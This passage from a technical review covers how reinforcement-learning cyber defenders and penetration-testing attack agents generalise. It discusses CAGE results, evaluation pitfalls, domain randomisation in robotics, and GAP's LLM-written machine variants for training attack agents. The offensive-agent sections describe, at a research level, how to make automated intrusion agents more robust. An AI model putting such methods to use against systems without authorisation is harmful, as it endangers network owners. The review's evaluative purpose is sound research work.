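King and colleagues slowed both scripted attackers, B-line and Meander, by making them skip about half their turns. CardiffUni, which has a specialist policy for each attacker and a rule for choosing between them, misidentified the slowed Meander as B-line and used the wrong specialist. In the worst case, its score became 1,982% worse. King and colleagues' agent did about as well as before or better. They tested its fixed-order version, so this result cannot come from the ability to handle any number or order of hosts.

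Rice and colleagues tested a more destructive attacker in CAGE 4, which has the same actions as the standard one but concentrates on damaging hosts it already controls. KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116, and the score of H-MARL, another leading defender, fell from −136 to −843. Some of this loss occurred because the attacker was more harmful, not because the defenders failed to generalise. Further training against the new attacker improved KEEP's score by an average of only 26 to 109 points in three runs, which suggests that unfamiliarity caused a fairly small part of the loss, though longer training might have helped more.

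Attackers can also gain abilities that did not exist when the defender was trained. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) added two such abilities to CAGE 2: flooding a host's services, and a form of intrusion that the defender detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. No scripted attacker used these abilities, so the researchers first trained an attacker that did. They then retrained KEEP against a mixture of the learned attacker, B-line and Meander. The table shows KEEP's results against the learned attacker, including the share of turns in which the critical service was disrupted.

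| New attacker abilities | Score before retraining | Score after | Service disrupted before | Service disrupted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −42.1 | −35.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Flooding | −392.4 | −21.3 | 43% | 0% |
| Harder-to-detect intrusion | −757.5 | −55.2 | 71% | 8% |
| Both | −894.1 | −39.7 | 63% | 0% |

Retraining recovered nearly all the loss but made KEEP slightly worse against the original attackers. Its score fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9 against B-line, and from −16.8 to between −18.8 and −21.7 against Meander. Potteiger and colleagues call this marginal, which is fair next to losses in the hundreds, although the penalty against B-line grew by as much as two-thirds.

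These results show that KEEP can adapt to a particular attacker when it can train against that attacker. The retrained defender faced the same learned attacker in the test, and the attacker was not retrained in response. A different attacker with the same two abilities might still succeed.

A learned attacker with no new abilities disrupted the critical service in 66% of turns against CardiffUni, the competition winner, whereas the scripted attackers B-line and Meander never disrupted it. KEEP kept its own learned attacker out entirely. Tests against the scripted attackers had not revealed this difference between the two defenders. Hicks and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 25 specialists, warn that training against simple, predictable attackers produces brittle defenders, and CardiffUni fits that description.

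### What the scores depend on

Weak testing is common in this field. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. It checked for 11 methodological pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, counting partial cases, with at least two in every paper. About 71% did not fully show that training had settled on a stable policy, and two-thirds did not adequately address variation between training runs. About 55% did not fully account for changes in the environment over time, most often because they assumed that the opponent's behaviour was fixed. Only seven of the papers concern autonomous network defence, and the review excluded multi-agent systems, so these figures describe deep reinforcement learning in security generally rather than the CAGE entries in particular.

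Its own experiments on network defence, however, used MiniCAGE, a reimplementation of CAGE 2. One experiment changed only who moves first in each turn. Defenders trained to move before the attacker scored −17.2 in that order but −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Defenders trained in the opposite order were much less sensitive to the change, going from −15.8 to −21.0. A real network has no turns, so a defender that relies on their order has learned something specific to the simulator.

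This weakens the case for using any CAGE score to predict performance on a real network. Wolk et al. and King et al. changed the hosts or the attacker but kept the simulator's other conventions, and a defender could pass all their tests while depending on one of those conventions. Comparisons between defenders within a single simulator are more reliable, as long as the differences are large.

A second experiment by McFadden and colleagues confirmed that defenders are sensitive to which attacker they face. Defenders trained only against B-line scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against Meander. Training against both attackers improved the score against Meander to −79.2 but worsened the score against B-line to −40.2. When the test mixed the two attackers, these defenders averaged −60.2, hardly different from the −61.4 of those trained only against B-line. Training against varied attackers can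 therefore shift losses from one attacker to another without reducing them much overall.

Small differences on a leaderboard mean very little. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 CAGE 4 games, changing only the random numbers it uses to pick actions, and its average score varied by up to 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart.

The score also includes a penalty that the CAGE 4 instructions do not list among the rewards. The simulator deducts one point for each order to restore a host, even if it discards the order because the agent is still busy with an earlier action. This penalty makes up 41% of KEEP's loss under standard conditions and about 40 of the 51 points between KEEP and H-MARL. It may also have put the conventional PPO agents in the TERLA study at a disadvantage because, unlike TERLA, they did not wait for each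 action to finish.

### Language models as defenders

A general-purpose language model needs no training on a particular network, so it might defend unfamiliar ones well. The CAGE evidence so far is limited and comes from old models. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared a team of five agents using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a team they trained using KEEP's design. Across several attacker strategies, the language models scored −2,547 on average and the KEEP team scored −493. Against an attacker that concentrated on critical services, the language models scored worse than no defence. They also took about 104 times as long as the KEEP team to play a game.

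Castro and colleagues ran only two games per test, and their setup put the language models at a disadvantage. The prompt did not mention the reward. It also left out the option of doing nothing, so the models kept issuing orders while an earlier action was still running. Rice and colleagues point out that CAGE 4 discards such orders, so some of the models' decisions never took effect. A better prompt might have closed part of the gap.

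Much stronger models now exist, and Claude Opus 4.6 defended practice networks well in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Those networks and attackers differ from the ones in CAGE, so the two results cannot be used to rank the defenders. A fair comparison would test a current language model and a trained graph agent on the same unseen networks, against an attacker new to both, and let the language model choose to wait.

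## Domain randomisation: how training on varied simulators works

The CAGE defenders that failed on changed networks or against new attackers had mostly trained on one network with one or two scripted attackers. Domain randomisation instead varies the simulator during training. The method comes from robotics, where training on a physical robot is slow and sometimes dangerous, and simulators leave out details such as wear and looseness in the gears. A policy trained in a single simulator may depend on that simulator's errors.

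### From camera images to a robot hand

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from one camera image. All the training images came from a crude simulator. For each image, the simulator randomised the lights and the colours and patterns of every surface, moved the camera slightly and added up to ten irrelevant objects. The images looked nothing like a real room, but Tobin and colleagues reasoned that with enough variety, a real image would be one more variation.

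The detectors' average error on 480 real images of eight geometric shapes was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in the simulator. A robot arm using two of them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Other researchers had already used randomised simulators, for example to fly a small drone, but not for tasks that needed this much precision.

Later that year, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, varied the physics instead of the images. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5) and the delay between actions. They made little effort to match the simulator to the real arm.

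| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomisation, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomisation, last eight steps as extra input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomisation, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

Randomisation clearly mattered, since the policy trained without it never succeeded on the real arm. The advantage of memory is less certain because there were so few trials.

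In both studies, people chose the ranges. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated this step in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their method, automatic domain randomisation, starts from a single calibrated setting. It repeatedly fixes one randomly chosen parameter at an edge of its range, draws the others at random from their ranges and measures how well the policy does. After enough of these tests, it moves that edge outwards by a fixed step if the average result is above an upper threshold, or back if it is below a lower one.

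They tested the method on a five-fingered robot hand that had to turn a block to one orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. The table shows average successes per trial, with ten trials on the robot for each policy. The widths are rough averages over all parameters, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training ranges | Width compared with hand-set ranges | Successes in simulation | Successes on the robot |
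|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 1 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 1.9 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies trained on wider ranges transferred better, but they had also trained for longer, and the last two used more computing power. The fairest comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the large automatic ones, because both policies trained for about 14 days with otherwise identical settings. The policy trained on automatic ranges still did much better on the robot, scoring 13.3 to 2.7.

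The same method trained the hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated experience. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand carried them out. The best policy solved a fully scrambled cube, which took 43 successful steps, in two of ten trials, and got at least halfway in six of the ten. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors. When only cameras tracked the cube, the policy never completed a full solve.

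### The objective and the training loop

Let ξ stand for the simulator's settings and p for the distribution they come from. If R(π, ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π under settings ξ, domain randomisation looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = the average of R(π, ξ) over ξ drawn from p.

Ordinary training maximises R(π, ξ₀) for a single setting ξ₀. Worst-case training maximises the lowest value of R(π, ξ) over all settings considered possible. For a cyber agent, ξ might describe which hosts a network contains or how often its alerts are wrong.

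The training loop differs from ordinary reinforcement learning only in that the simulator keeps changing:

1. The designer chooses which settings to vary and a range or distribution for each.
2. At the start of an episode, the program draws a value for every setting.
3. The current policy runs in that version of the simulator. It receives its usual observations but not the values drawn.
4. The learning algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy.
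5. The program returns to step 2 and draws new values, until training ends.

The finished policy then runs on the real system without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. In Peng and colleagues' system, a second network estimated future rewards during training and did receive the drawn values. This made learning easier, and the robot did not need that network after training.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends redrawing each simulator setting as often as it changes in reality. An object's mass, for example, should stay constant through an episode, while Peng and colleagues redrew the sensor noise at every step.

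### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses a number a and loses (a − g)², where g is an unknown plant setting. If g is always 1 in training, the agent learns a = 1 and loses 1 when it meets a plant with g = 2. If g instead comes from a distribution with mean m and variance v, the average loss is

(a − m)² + v.

The best single action is therefore a = m, which still gives an average loss of v. For a uniform range of width w, v is w²/12, so doubling the width quadruples this loss.

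| Training | Action | Loss at g = 1 | Loss at g = 2 | Loss at g = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| g uniform from 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| g uniform from 0 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Agent measures g first | about g | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

Training on 1 to 2 raises the loss at the old setting by 0.25 and reduces the loss at the new one from 1 to 0.25, but the range is too narrow for a plant with g = 4. Training on 0 to 4 raises the loss at the old setting by 1, which equals the loss of the agent with no randomisation after the change. This agent performs perfectly at g = 2 only because 2 happens to be the middle of its training range.

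A similar compromise may explain why, in the MiniCAGE experiment by McFadden and colleagues, training against both attackers brought little overall benefit.

Training for the average case and training for the worst case lead to different choices when some settings are rare. If g is 1 in 90% of episodes and 2 in the rest, averaging gives a = 1.1, with a loss of 0.01 in the common case and 0.81 in the rare one. Worst-case training gives a = 1.5, with a loss of 0.25 in both. Its average loss is higher (0.25 instead of 0.09), but it might suit a defender better if an intruder can deliberately cause the rare setting.

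Planning for the worst case doesn't always give the best results. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) compared three ways of ranking plans in a simulated pushing task. Ranking by the worst outcome generally performed worst, and it got worse with more randomised simulators. Ranking by the average came second.

### How memory identifies the setting

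The last row of the table requires an agent that can find out what g is. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, g stays fixed between 0 and 4, and the agent sees its loss after each step. An agent without memory plays a = 2 every time and loses 13.3 in total on average. An agent with memory can play a = 0 first, lose g², work out g from that loss and play a = g from then on. Its average total loss is 5.3. At g = 1 it loses 1 in total and the other agent loses 10, so a wide range adds much less to its loss. It takes the loss from that first move only once per episode, so memory helps more in long episodes and not at all in one-step episodes.

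Akkaya and colleagues looked for this behaviour in their robot hand, whose policy had a learned memory. Flipping the cube took about 5.6 seconds early in a simulated trial and about 4 seconds later on. They also trained a small separate network to read the cube's size and mass from the policy's memory, although the policy had not been trained to store either. The network's accuracy at judging whether the cube was larger or smaller than average rose from near chance at the start of a trial to more than 80% later. For mass, it reached only 50% to 60%.

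Memory can also hold information that is out of date. When the researchers changed the physical settings mid-trial by redrawing them, the hand slowed and then recovered. It was more likely to fail than when they erased the policy's memory and left the physics alone, probably because the policy was still acting on the old settings. In another test, they disabled a random joint partway through. The policy adjusted but still performed slightly worse than in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. A policy trained on settings that stay fixed within each episode may therefore handle a new plant better than a change in the plant it is already controlling.

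Some groups of systems need a controller with memory. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers groups of linear systems that no single fixed linear controller can stabilise if it reacts only to the current state. A linear controller that also uses a few past states can stabilise every system in such a group.

### What the theory guarantees

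Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, asked when a policy trained this way must do well in reality without any real training data. They measure the shortfall

Gap(π) = R(best policy for the real system, real) − R(π, real).

This differs from the generalisation gap, which compares a policy's training and test scores. An episode has H steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed H.

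The results rest on several assumptions. The real system must be one of the simulator's possible versions. Training must find the policy with memory that performs best on average across those versions. From any state, some policy must be able to reach any other state within D steps on average, which rules out irreversible mistakes. Without this last condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H, which makes the guarantee worthless. Data theft would break the condition, because a defender can't take back data that an intruder has copied.

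To sketch the proof, suppose there are M versions of the simulator, and some policy with memory never falls more than C short of the best possible result in any of them. The randomised policy has the highest average return, so its average shortfall is also at most C. Because no shortfall can be negative, the shortfall in any single version, including the real one, is at most M × C.

It remains to find a policy with a small C. If every two versions behave noticeably differently somewhere, a policy can test those situations, identify the real system and then act optimally. The shortfall then grows only with a power of the logarithm of H. If some versions are nearly identical, identification may be impossible, but the shortfall is still at most of the order of

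D × √(M³ H log(MH)).

This grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no policy can avoid a shortfall of the order of √(DMH).

This guarantee is very weak for realistic episodes. With M = 100 and D = 10, and assuming the formula's unstated constant is 1, the bound drops below H only after about 2.6 billion steps. The theorem helps explain why randomisation and memory work together, but it can't predict how a particular agent will perform.

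Most simulators have parameters with continuous ranges, so they have infinitely many versions. For these simulators, 1/ν replaces M in the bound, where ν is the probability of drawing a version close to the real one, and policies must perform similarly in similar versions. If "close" means within a tenth of the range for each of six independent parameters, ν is one in a million. Each added parameter then makes the bound much worse. Yet Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters and reached 89% on the real arm, perhaps because many of those parameters hardly affect the task.

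*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the three training objectives for linear systems. The designer runs N experiments on the real system, estimates its parameters, and then either trusts the estimate, averages over a distribution around it or prepares for the worst case. In all three cases, the excess cost over that of a perfectly informed controller falls as 1/N. Trusting the estimate matches the best possible rate up to a constant factor, and averaging can too. With plenty of data, the worst-case method has a larger bound on this excess cost, but it can keep a system stable when the estimate is still rough.

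Their bound for averaging includes a term that grows with the variance of the distribution, weighted by how much each parameter affects control. This term plays the same role as v in the worked example. They recommend a uniform distribution over the region that probably contains the true parameters, and this region shrinks as more data arrive.

Another approach fits the distribution of simulator settings to recordings from the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, 2025) choose the distribution that makes the recorded state changes most likely. They prove that with enough data this distribution converges on the true settings, provided that the simulator can match the real system and the recordings distinguish the true settings from all others. If several settings fit the recordings equally well, the method can only narrow the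 choice to those.

This proof requires data from a system that doesn't change, which seriously limits its use where drift is the problem. As the fitted distribution narrows, training becomes more like training on a single setting, so the policy could handle a later change in the plant as poorly as one trained without randomisation. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026), which proves convergence for a related training method, leaves systems that vary over time to future work.

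### How wide the ranges should be

Wide ranges reduce performance at ordinary settings. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (Xiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that extensive randomisation makes four-legged robots overly cautious, because the policy favours stability in difficult conditions over accuracy in easy ones. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the error in a walking robot's forward speed was 0.35 metres per second after training on narrow ranges, 0.20 on intermediate ones and 0.27 on wide ones.

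Measuring the real system can be a better use of effort than widening the ranges. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested this with two simulated pendulums, one standing in for the real system. The stand-in had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, and the designer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Scores are negative, and higher is better.

| Training | Average score on the hidden pendulum |
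|---|---|
| Initial guess, no randomisation | −771 |
| Both parameters uniform from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| Estimate from 10 measurement runs, no randomisation | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 measurement runs, no randomisation | −337 |

The wide range contained the true values but was hardly better than the wrong guess. Once any measurements were available, randomising around the estimate lowered the score, by between 165 and 198 points for the widest band. Rizvi and Tomar limit this conclusion because only two parameters were unknown and the simulator could reproduce the hidden pendulum exactly, which is rarely possible with a real machine. Without measurements, randomisation helped when the initial guess was further from the truth. The policies also seem to have had no memory, so they couldn't identify the pendulum while controlling it.

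*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends combining the two approaches by measuring what can be measured and randomising within the remaining uncertainty. It also warns that implausible combinations of settings can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. In a simulated company network, an equivalent mistake would be to choose each machine's operating system and software independently at random, so that many machines run programs their operating systems don't support.

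Several methods choose the ranges automatically. DORAEMON, from *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), searches for the most varied distribution that still keeps the policy's success rate above a chosen level. *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills* (Curtis, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to represent the distribution, which allows more complicated shapes than a separate range for each parameter. It reports greater robustness than with simpler learned distributions in six simulated tasks and one real one. Automatic widening is now a standard feature of robotics software such as *Isaac Lab* (2025).

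Gradual widening also speeds up training. Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges of four different widths. Wider ranges took longer to train on, and the policy whose ranges grew step by step learned fastest. However, all methods that widen ranges according to the policy's success are limited because they measure what the policy can cope with in simulation, which may differ from what it will meet in reality.

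### Changes that training never varied

Researchers usually test a randomised policy on new settings drawn from the same ranges as in training. In *GzDRL* (2026), for example, a simulated drone balanced a pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10% either way. A policy trained with this variation scored 643 over 1,000 varied episodes, compared with 440 for a policy trained on fixed values. This is good evidence that randomisation helps with those variations. The test did not include wind or a failing sensor, so it provides little evidence about how well the policy would handle them.

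The robot hand results show that such tests can be misleading. The policy with hand-set ranges averaged 42.5 successes out of 50 on new draws from its own ranges but only 2.7 on the robot. Simulated scores can also hide the benefit of randomisation. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without it did about equally well in simulation. Akkaya and colleagues also trained the network that located the cube both ways. Without randomisation, its error in judging the cube's orientation was 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones, compared with 6.5° and 8° with randomisation.

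Leaving one factor out of the randomisation shows how much a policy depends on it. When Tobin and colleagues trained without irrelevant objects on the table but still varied everything else, the error on real images containing such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Peng and colleagues still varied dozens of other parameters when they left one out, but success on the real arm fell from 89% to 29% with a fixed delay between actions, to 25% without simulated sensor noise, and to 48% with fixed puck friction.

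Designers sometimes have to improve the simulator before randomising it. According to the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), randomised physics alone was not enough for an early four-legged robot. The robot's designers had to build a better model of the motors and then randomise what was still uncertain.

Policies sometimes handle changes that nobody planned for. Peng and colleagues attached a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, and their policy still succeeded in 91% of trials. The robot hand kept turning the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together, although Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeded.

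The worked example suggests why some unplanned changes are harmless. Suppose the loss is (a − g − h)², where h was 0 throughout training but is now 1. An agent that reads g from a dedicated sensor and plays a = g will lose 1 at every step, however widely g varied in training. An agent that works out the right action from its losses will lose nothing after its first step, because g = 1 and h = 1 together have the same effect as a familiar change, g = 2. The packet of crisps may be a similar case, since it mainly reduced friction, which training had varied by a factor of 50. Even an agent that learns from its losses would fail if a change had an unfamiliar effect, such as a control signal that starts working in reverse.

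A stricter test therefore leaves one kind of change out of training and tests the policy on it. For a network defender, the designer could vary the hosts and the workload in training, then test on a new firewall layout or a new type of attacker. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for each group of conditions as well as the overall average, because a good average can hide a group in which the policy fails. *SPiDR* (2025) points out that a policy can also respect a safety limit on average across the randomised simulators and still break it in the real system.

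Even a stricter test covers only the changes its designer thought of, so some researchers also try to detect when a policy faces conditions unlike those it was trained on. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) combines such detection with further adaptation of the policy. Curtis and colleagues similarly use their learned distribution to estimate whether a robot's skill is likely to work in its current situation. A network defender with such a detector could hand control to a person when the network no longer resembles anything in its training.

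## Penetration-testing agents trained on randomised hosts

Researchers have also used domain randomisation to train attack agents for penetration testing. Penetration testers, with the owner's permission, look for weaknesses in an organisation's machines as an intruder would, then report them so that the owner can fix them. Researchers want to automate this work because it is slow and needs scarce specialists. But an agent trained on one machine often fails on another with the same flaw if the settings differ.

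Zhou, Liu and colleagues were among the first to try domain randomisation on this problem, with a method they call GAP (*Mind the Gap*, 2024). The journal version, published under the same title in 2025, reports the same results and adds some detail on the method.

### From one machine to several variants

GAP starts with a single virtual machine that has one known flaw, and goes through these steps:

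1. The agent learns to break into the machine by reinforcement learning. It knows nothing about the machine at first. What it finds out, such as the operating system and the services on offer, arrives as text, which a pretrained language encoder turns into numbers. Useful information earns 100 points, breaking in earns 1,000, and a wrong or illogical action costs 10.
2. The program records the machine's responses and builds a simulation from them.
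3. A language model, GLM-4, receives a public description of the flaw and the recorded configuration. It then writes plausible variants, for example with other software versions or a different set of services.
4. The agent trains across the simulated variants by meta-learning.
5. The finished policy goes back to virtual machines for testing.

A language model is useful in step 3 because the parts of a configuration have to fit together, and choosing each part separately at random would not ensure that they do.

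Zhou and colleagues argue that training in the simulation is, in theory, equivalent to training on the original machine, because both give the same responses. This argument does not extend to the variants, because nobody built those machines and the language model could only predict their responses. According to the journal version, human experts excluded variants with obvious errors or inconsistencies.

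### Meta-learning step by step

GAP uses MAML, the meta-learning method from the NetSecGame experiment, which looks for parameters that work well after a short round of practice. On each variant in turn, the agent starts from the same parameters φ, plays some episodes, takes a practice step of size α and then plays new episodes with the practised parameters φᵢ′. Once every variant has had its turn, the program updates the original parameters:

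φ ← φ + β∇[J₁(φ₁′) + J₂(φ₂′) + …],

where Jᵢ is the expected total reward on variant i and β is another step size. It then discards the practised parameters and starts the next round from the new φ.

Plain domain randomisation has no practice step and raises J₁(φ) + J₂(φ) + … directly. The two methods can choose very different parameters. Suppose φ is a single number and there are two machines, A with loss φ² and B with loss (φ − 5)²/4. With α = 0.4, one practice step covers 80% of the distance to the best value on A but only 20% on B.

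| Training | Chosen φ | Total loss without practice | Total loss after one practice step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation alone | 1 | 5.00 | 2.60 |
| MAML | 4 | 16.25 | 0.80 |

MAML starts close to B, where further training helps least, and relies on that training to correct its error on A. It does much worse than plain randomisation before the first training step but much better after it. MAML is therefore an odd choice for zero-shot transfer, which allows no further training, although MAML and plain randomisation may produce similar parameters when the variants are very similar.

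### The same flaw on a different configuration

The zero-shot test covered 20 flaws. For each one, Zhou and colleagues made three test machines by hand, 60 in total, changing things like the services and operating system version but keeping the flaw. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

They compared GAP with two agents trained only on the original machine. One used PPO, the standard method that many of the CAGE defenders also used. The other was an earlier agent from largely the same research group, designed to handle many possible actions.

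| Agent | Success on test machines | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent, original machine only | 14% | 990 |
| PPO, original machine only | 44% | 624 |
| GAP, three variants | 83% | 172 |
| GAP, five variants | 92% | 52 |
| GAP, eight variants | 91% | 61 |

The difference between GAP and the other agents is far too large to be due to chance. However, the drop in reward from training to testing adds little information beyond the success rates. Breaking in is worth 1,000 points, so an agent that always succeeds in training but fails on 17% of the test machines should lose about 170 points, close to the 172 in the table. The two baselines lost somewhat more than this calculation predicts, probably because failed attempts also incur penalties.

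Going from three variants to five gained about five machines out of 60, while going from five to eight changed the result by less than one machine. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agent had reached a saturation point. The language model's later variants may instead have resembled its earlier ones and so added little variety.

This test improves on most of the simulator studies because its target machines ran real software. However, the researchers designed the test machines themselves and changed the same kinds of settings that the language model had varied in training. The result is good evidence that randomisation protects an agent against changes its designers expected, but it provides little evidence about other changes. Each target was also a single machine with no active defender. Zhou and colleagues call their test environments somewhat idealised and mention decoy systems as one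 complication they left out.

### Adapting to a different flaw

In a harder test, the agents continued training for 500 episodes on a machine with a different, randomly chosen flaw, choosing from 1,000 possible actions. GAP's training had never included this kind of change, because its variants all shared one flaw.

One measure of transfer is the starting reward, often called jumpstart, which is how much an agent earns when it begins training in the new environment. A high starting reward means that earlier training helped before the agent had learned much about the new machine. A dash in the table marks a time that the paper shows only in a chart.

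| Earlier training | Starting reward | Time for 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 4,045 seconds |
| PPO | 130 | – |
| Earlier agent | 367 | 3,129 seconds |
| GAP | 589 | 2,429 seconds |

An agent earns 100 points for each useful piece of information, and gathering information works in much the same way on any machine, so it could earn several hundred points before finding the new flaw. GAP's starting reward of 589 therefore does not mean that it broke in 59% of the time. The points for gathering information may also explain why the earlier agent came second here but last in the zero-shot test. It could have learned general ways of gathering information that carried over to new flaws, while still depending on details of the original machine to recognise the old one.

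Zhou and colleagues report that GAP reduced training time by about 40% compared with learning from scratch. This does not show how much sooner GAP mastered the task, because every agent trained for 500 episodes regardless of its progress. GAP averaged about 4.9 seconds per episode and the agent learning from scratch about 8.1, presumably because an agent that breaks in sooner needs fewer steps. If so, training time largely reflects how well the agent performed during training.

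This also weakens the reported correlation of about −0.99 between starting reward and training time, which rests on only four methods. GAP and the earlier agent converged at similar speeds, so GAP's advantage seems to have been mostly a better start. The training times also cover only the new machine and exclude the time GAP spent beforehand learning on the original machine and its variants.

### Randomisation or meta-learning

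Neither version of the paper separates the effects of randomisation and meta-learning, because GAP uses both and the agents it was compared with use neither. An obvious missing comparison is with PPO trained on the same five variants without practice steps. If PPO also succeeded on about 90% of the test machines, meta-learning would be unnecessary for zero-shot transfer.

There is some reason to expect that outcome. MAML prepares an agent to learn from practice, and the zero-shot test allows none. Meta-learning also had mixed results in the NetSecGame experiment, where one of the two agents that used it did worse than random choice. It may matter more for the starting reward and later adaptation, but the same comparison is missing for either.

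### Configurations written by a language model

GAP needed only a few variants of one machine, so experts could check them by hand. For large numbers of whole networks, the checks would have to be automatic. Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026), in *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, used a language model to write configurations for a network simulator and kept only those that were consistent and ran. About 40% passed when the model filled in a template, 55% when it worked from instructions alone and 70% when it edited a correct example.

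GAP also gives its language model an example, so this result supports its design, but only roughly, because there were 25 attempts per method and the difference between 55% and 70% is about four configurations. The most common errors involved relations between parts, such as firewall rules that did not match. When the researchers told the model to correct a mistake and remember the corrected version as a good example, its later configurations tended to contain more subtle errors. Keeping one fixed example and discarding failures worked better.

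In *AgentCyTE* (2025), a language model designs runnable network scenarios and fixed rules check them. Such rules can catch contradictions, but a consistent configuration can still look nothing like a real company's network. If the language model mostly writes typical configurations, an agent trained on them will also get little practice with unusual ones.

New configurations could be useful for testing as well as training. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) reports that an agent based on a leading language model completed every attack chain it was given, and concludes that measuring further progress will require targets whose solutions no model has been trained on. Variants like GAP's would only partly meet this need, because they change a machine's settings but keep its flaw, and a model trained on text about the flaw would still have an advantage.

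### Randomising whole networks

Later studies have applied randomisation to simulated networks without meta-learning. In *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, the simulator generates a new network of five to eight hosts for every episode, with new operating systems and services. The study compares several ways of giving the agent a memory. Adding past observations to the current one worked better than more complex memory networks, and the agent learned up to four times faster than with other approaches. This is probably because a host's software stays the same throughout an episode, so the agent only needs a record of what it has found. All the agents trained on changing networks, so the study does not measure how much the randomisation helped.

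*NASimJax* tests whether drawing networks at random is the best way to use a generator, by comparing domain randomisation with two main alternatives. Prioritised level replay keeps the networks on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes small changes to such networks to create new ones. The agents trained on networks of 16, 26 or 40 hosts at three densities, where density is the chance that two subnets are connected. The tests covered five densities, with 50 unseen networks for each, and every training set-up had five runs.

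With 16 hosts, the training method made little difference. With 26 hosts and the densest training networks, agents trained by domain randomisation solved only about 29% of the test networks, and about 19% when they had a learned memory. Agents trained by the other methods with the same memory all solved more than 90%. But for the 26- and 40-host networks, every method did best after training on the sparsest networks, even when the test networks were denser.

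The difficulty of the training tasks probably explains this result. In a sparse network, the attacker can reach few hosts, so many tasks are short and the agent can learn them early. In a dense network, nearly every task is long, and an untrained agent usually succeeds too rarely to learn much. Training on a distribution that matches the intended targets can therefore work less well than training on an easier one. GAP avoided this problem because its variants were single machines of presumably similar difficulty, but a version for whole networks would have to address it.

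These results concern only density, because each comparison kept the number of hosts and the share of vulnerable software fixed. Large networks remain hard for these agents. After a billion training steps with domain randomisation on 40-host networks of medium density, PPO solved about 15% of new networks from the same generator, and a rival learning method solved about 37%. The simulator has no defenders, and the study did not test the agents on real software.

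### Translating between simulators

Randomisation within one simulator cannot prepare an agent for another that describes networks in a different format. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026) uses fixed rules to convert each simulator's observations into a common description of how far an attack has progressed on each host, and to convert the agent's choices back into the simulator's actions. An optional learned encoder makes observations from the two simulators more alike. The agent needs no retraining, but the encoder needs sample observations from the target simulator, which can be collected by taking random actions in it.

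The table shows how often agents trained in a simulator called CyberWheel won there and in NetSecGame. The NetSecGame figures come from 1,500 games per method.

| Method | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 0.2% |
| No translation | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Fixed translation rules | 99.1% | 47.4% |
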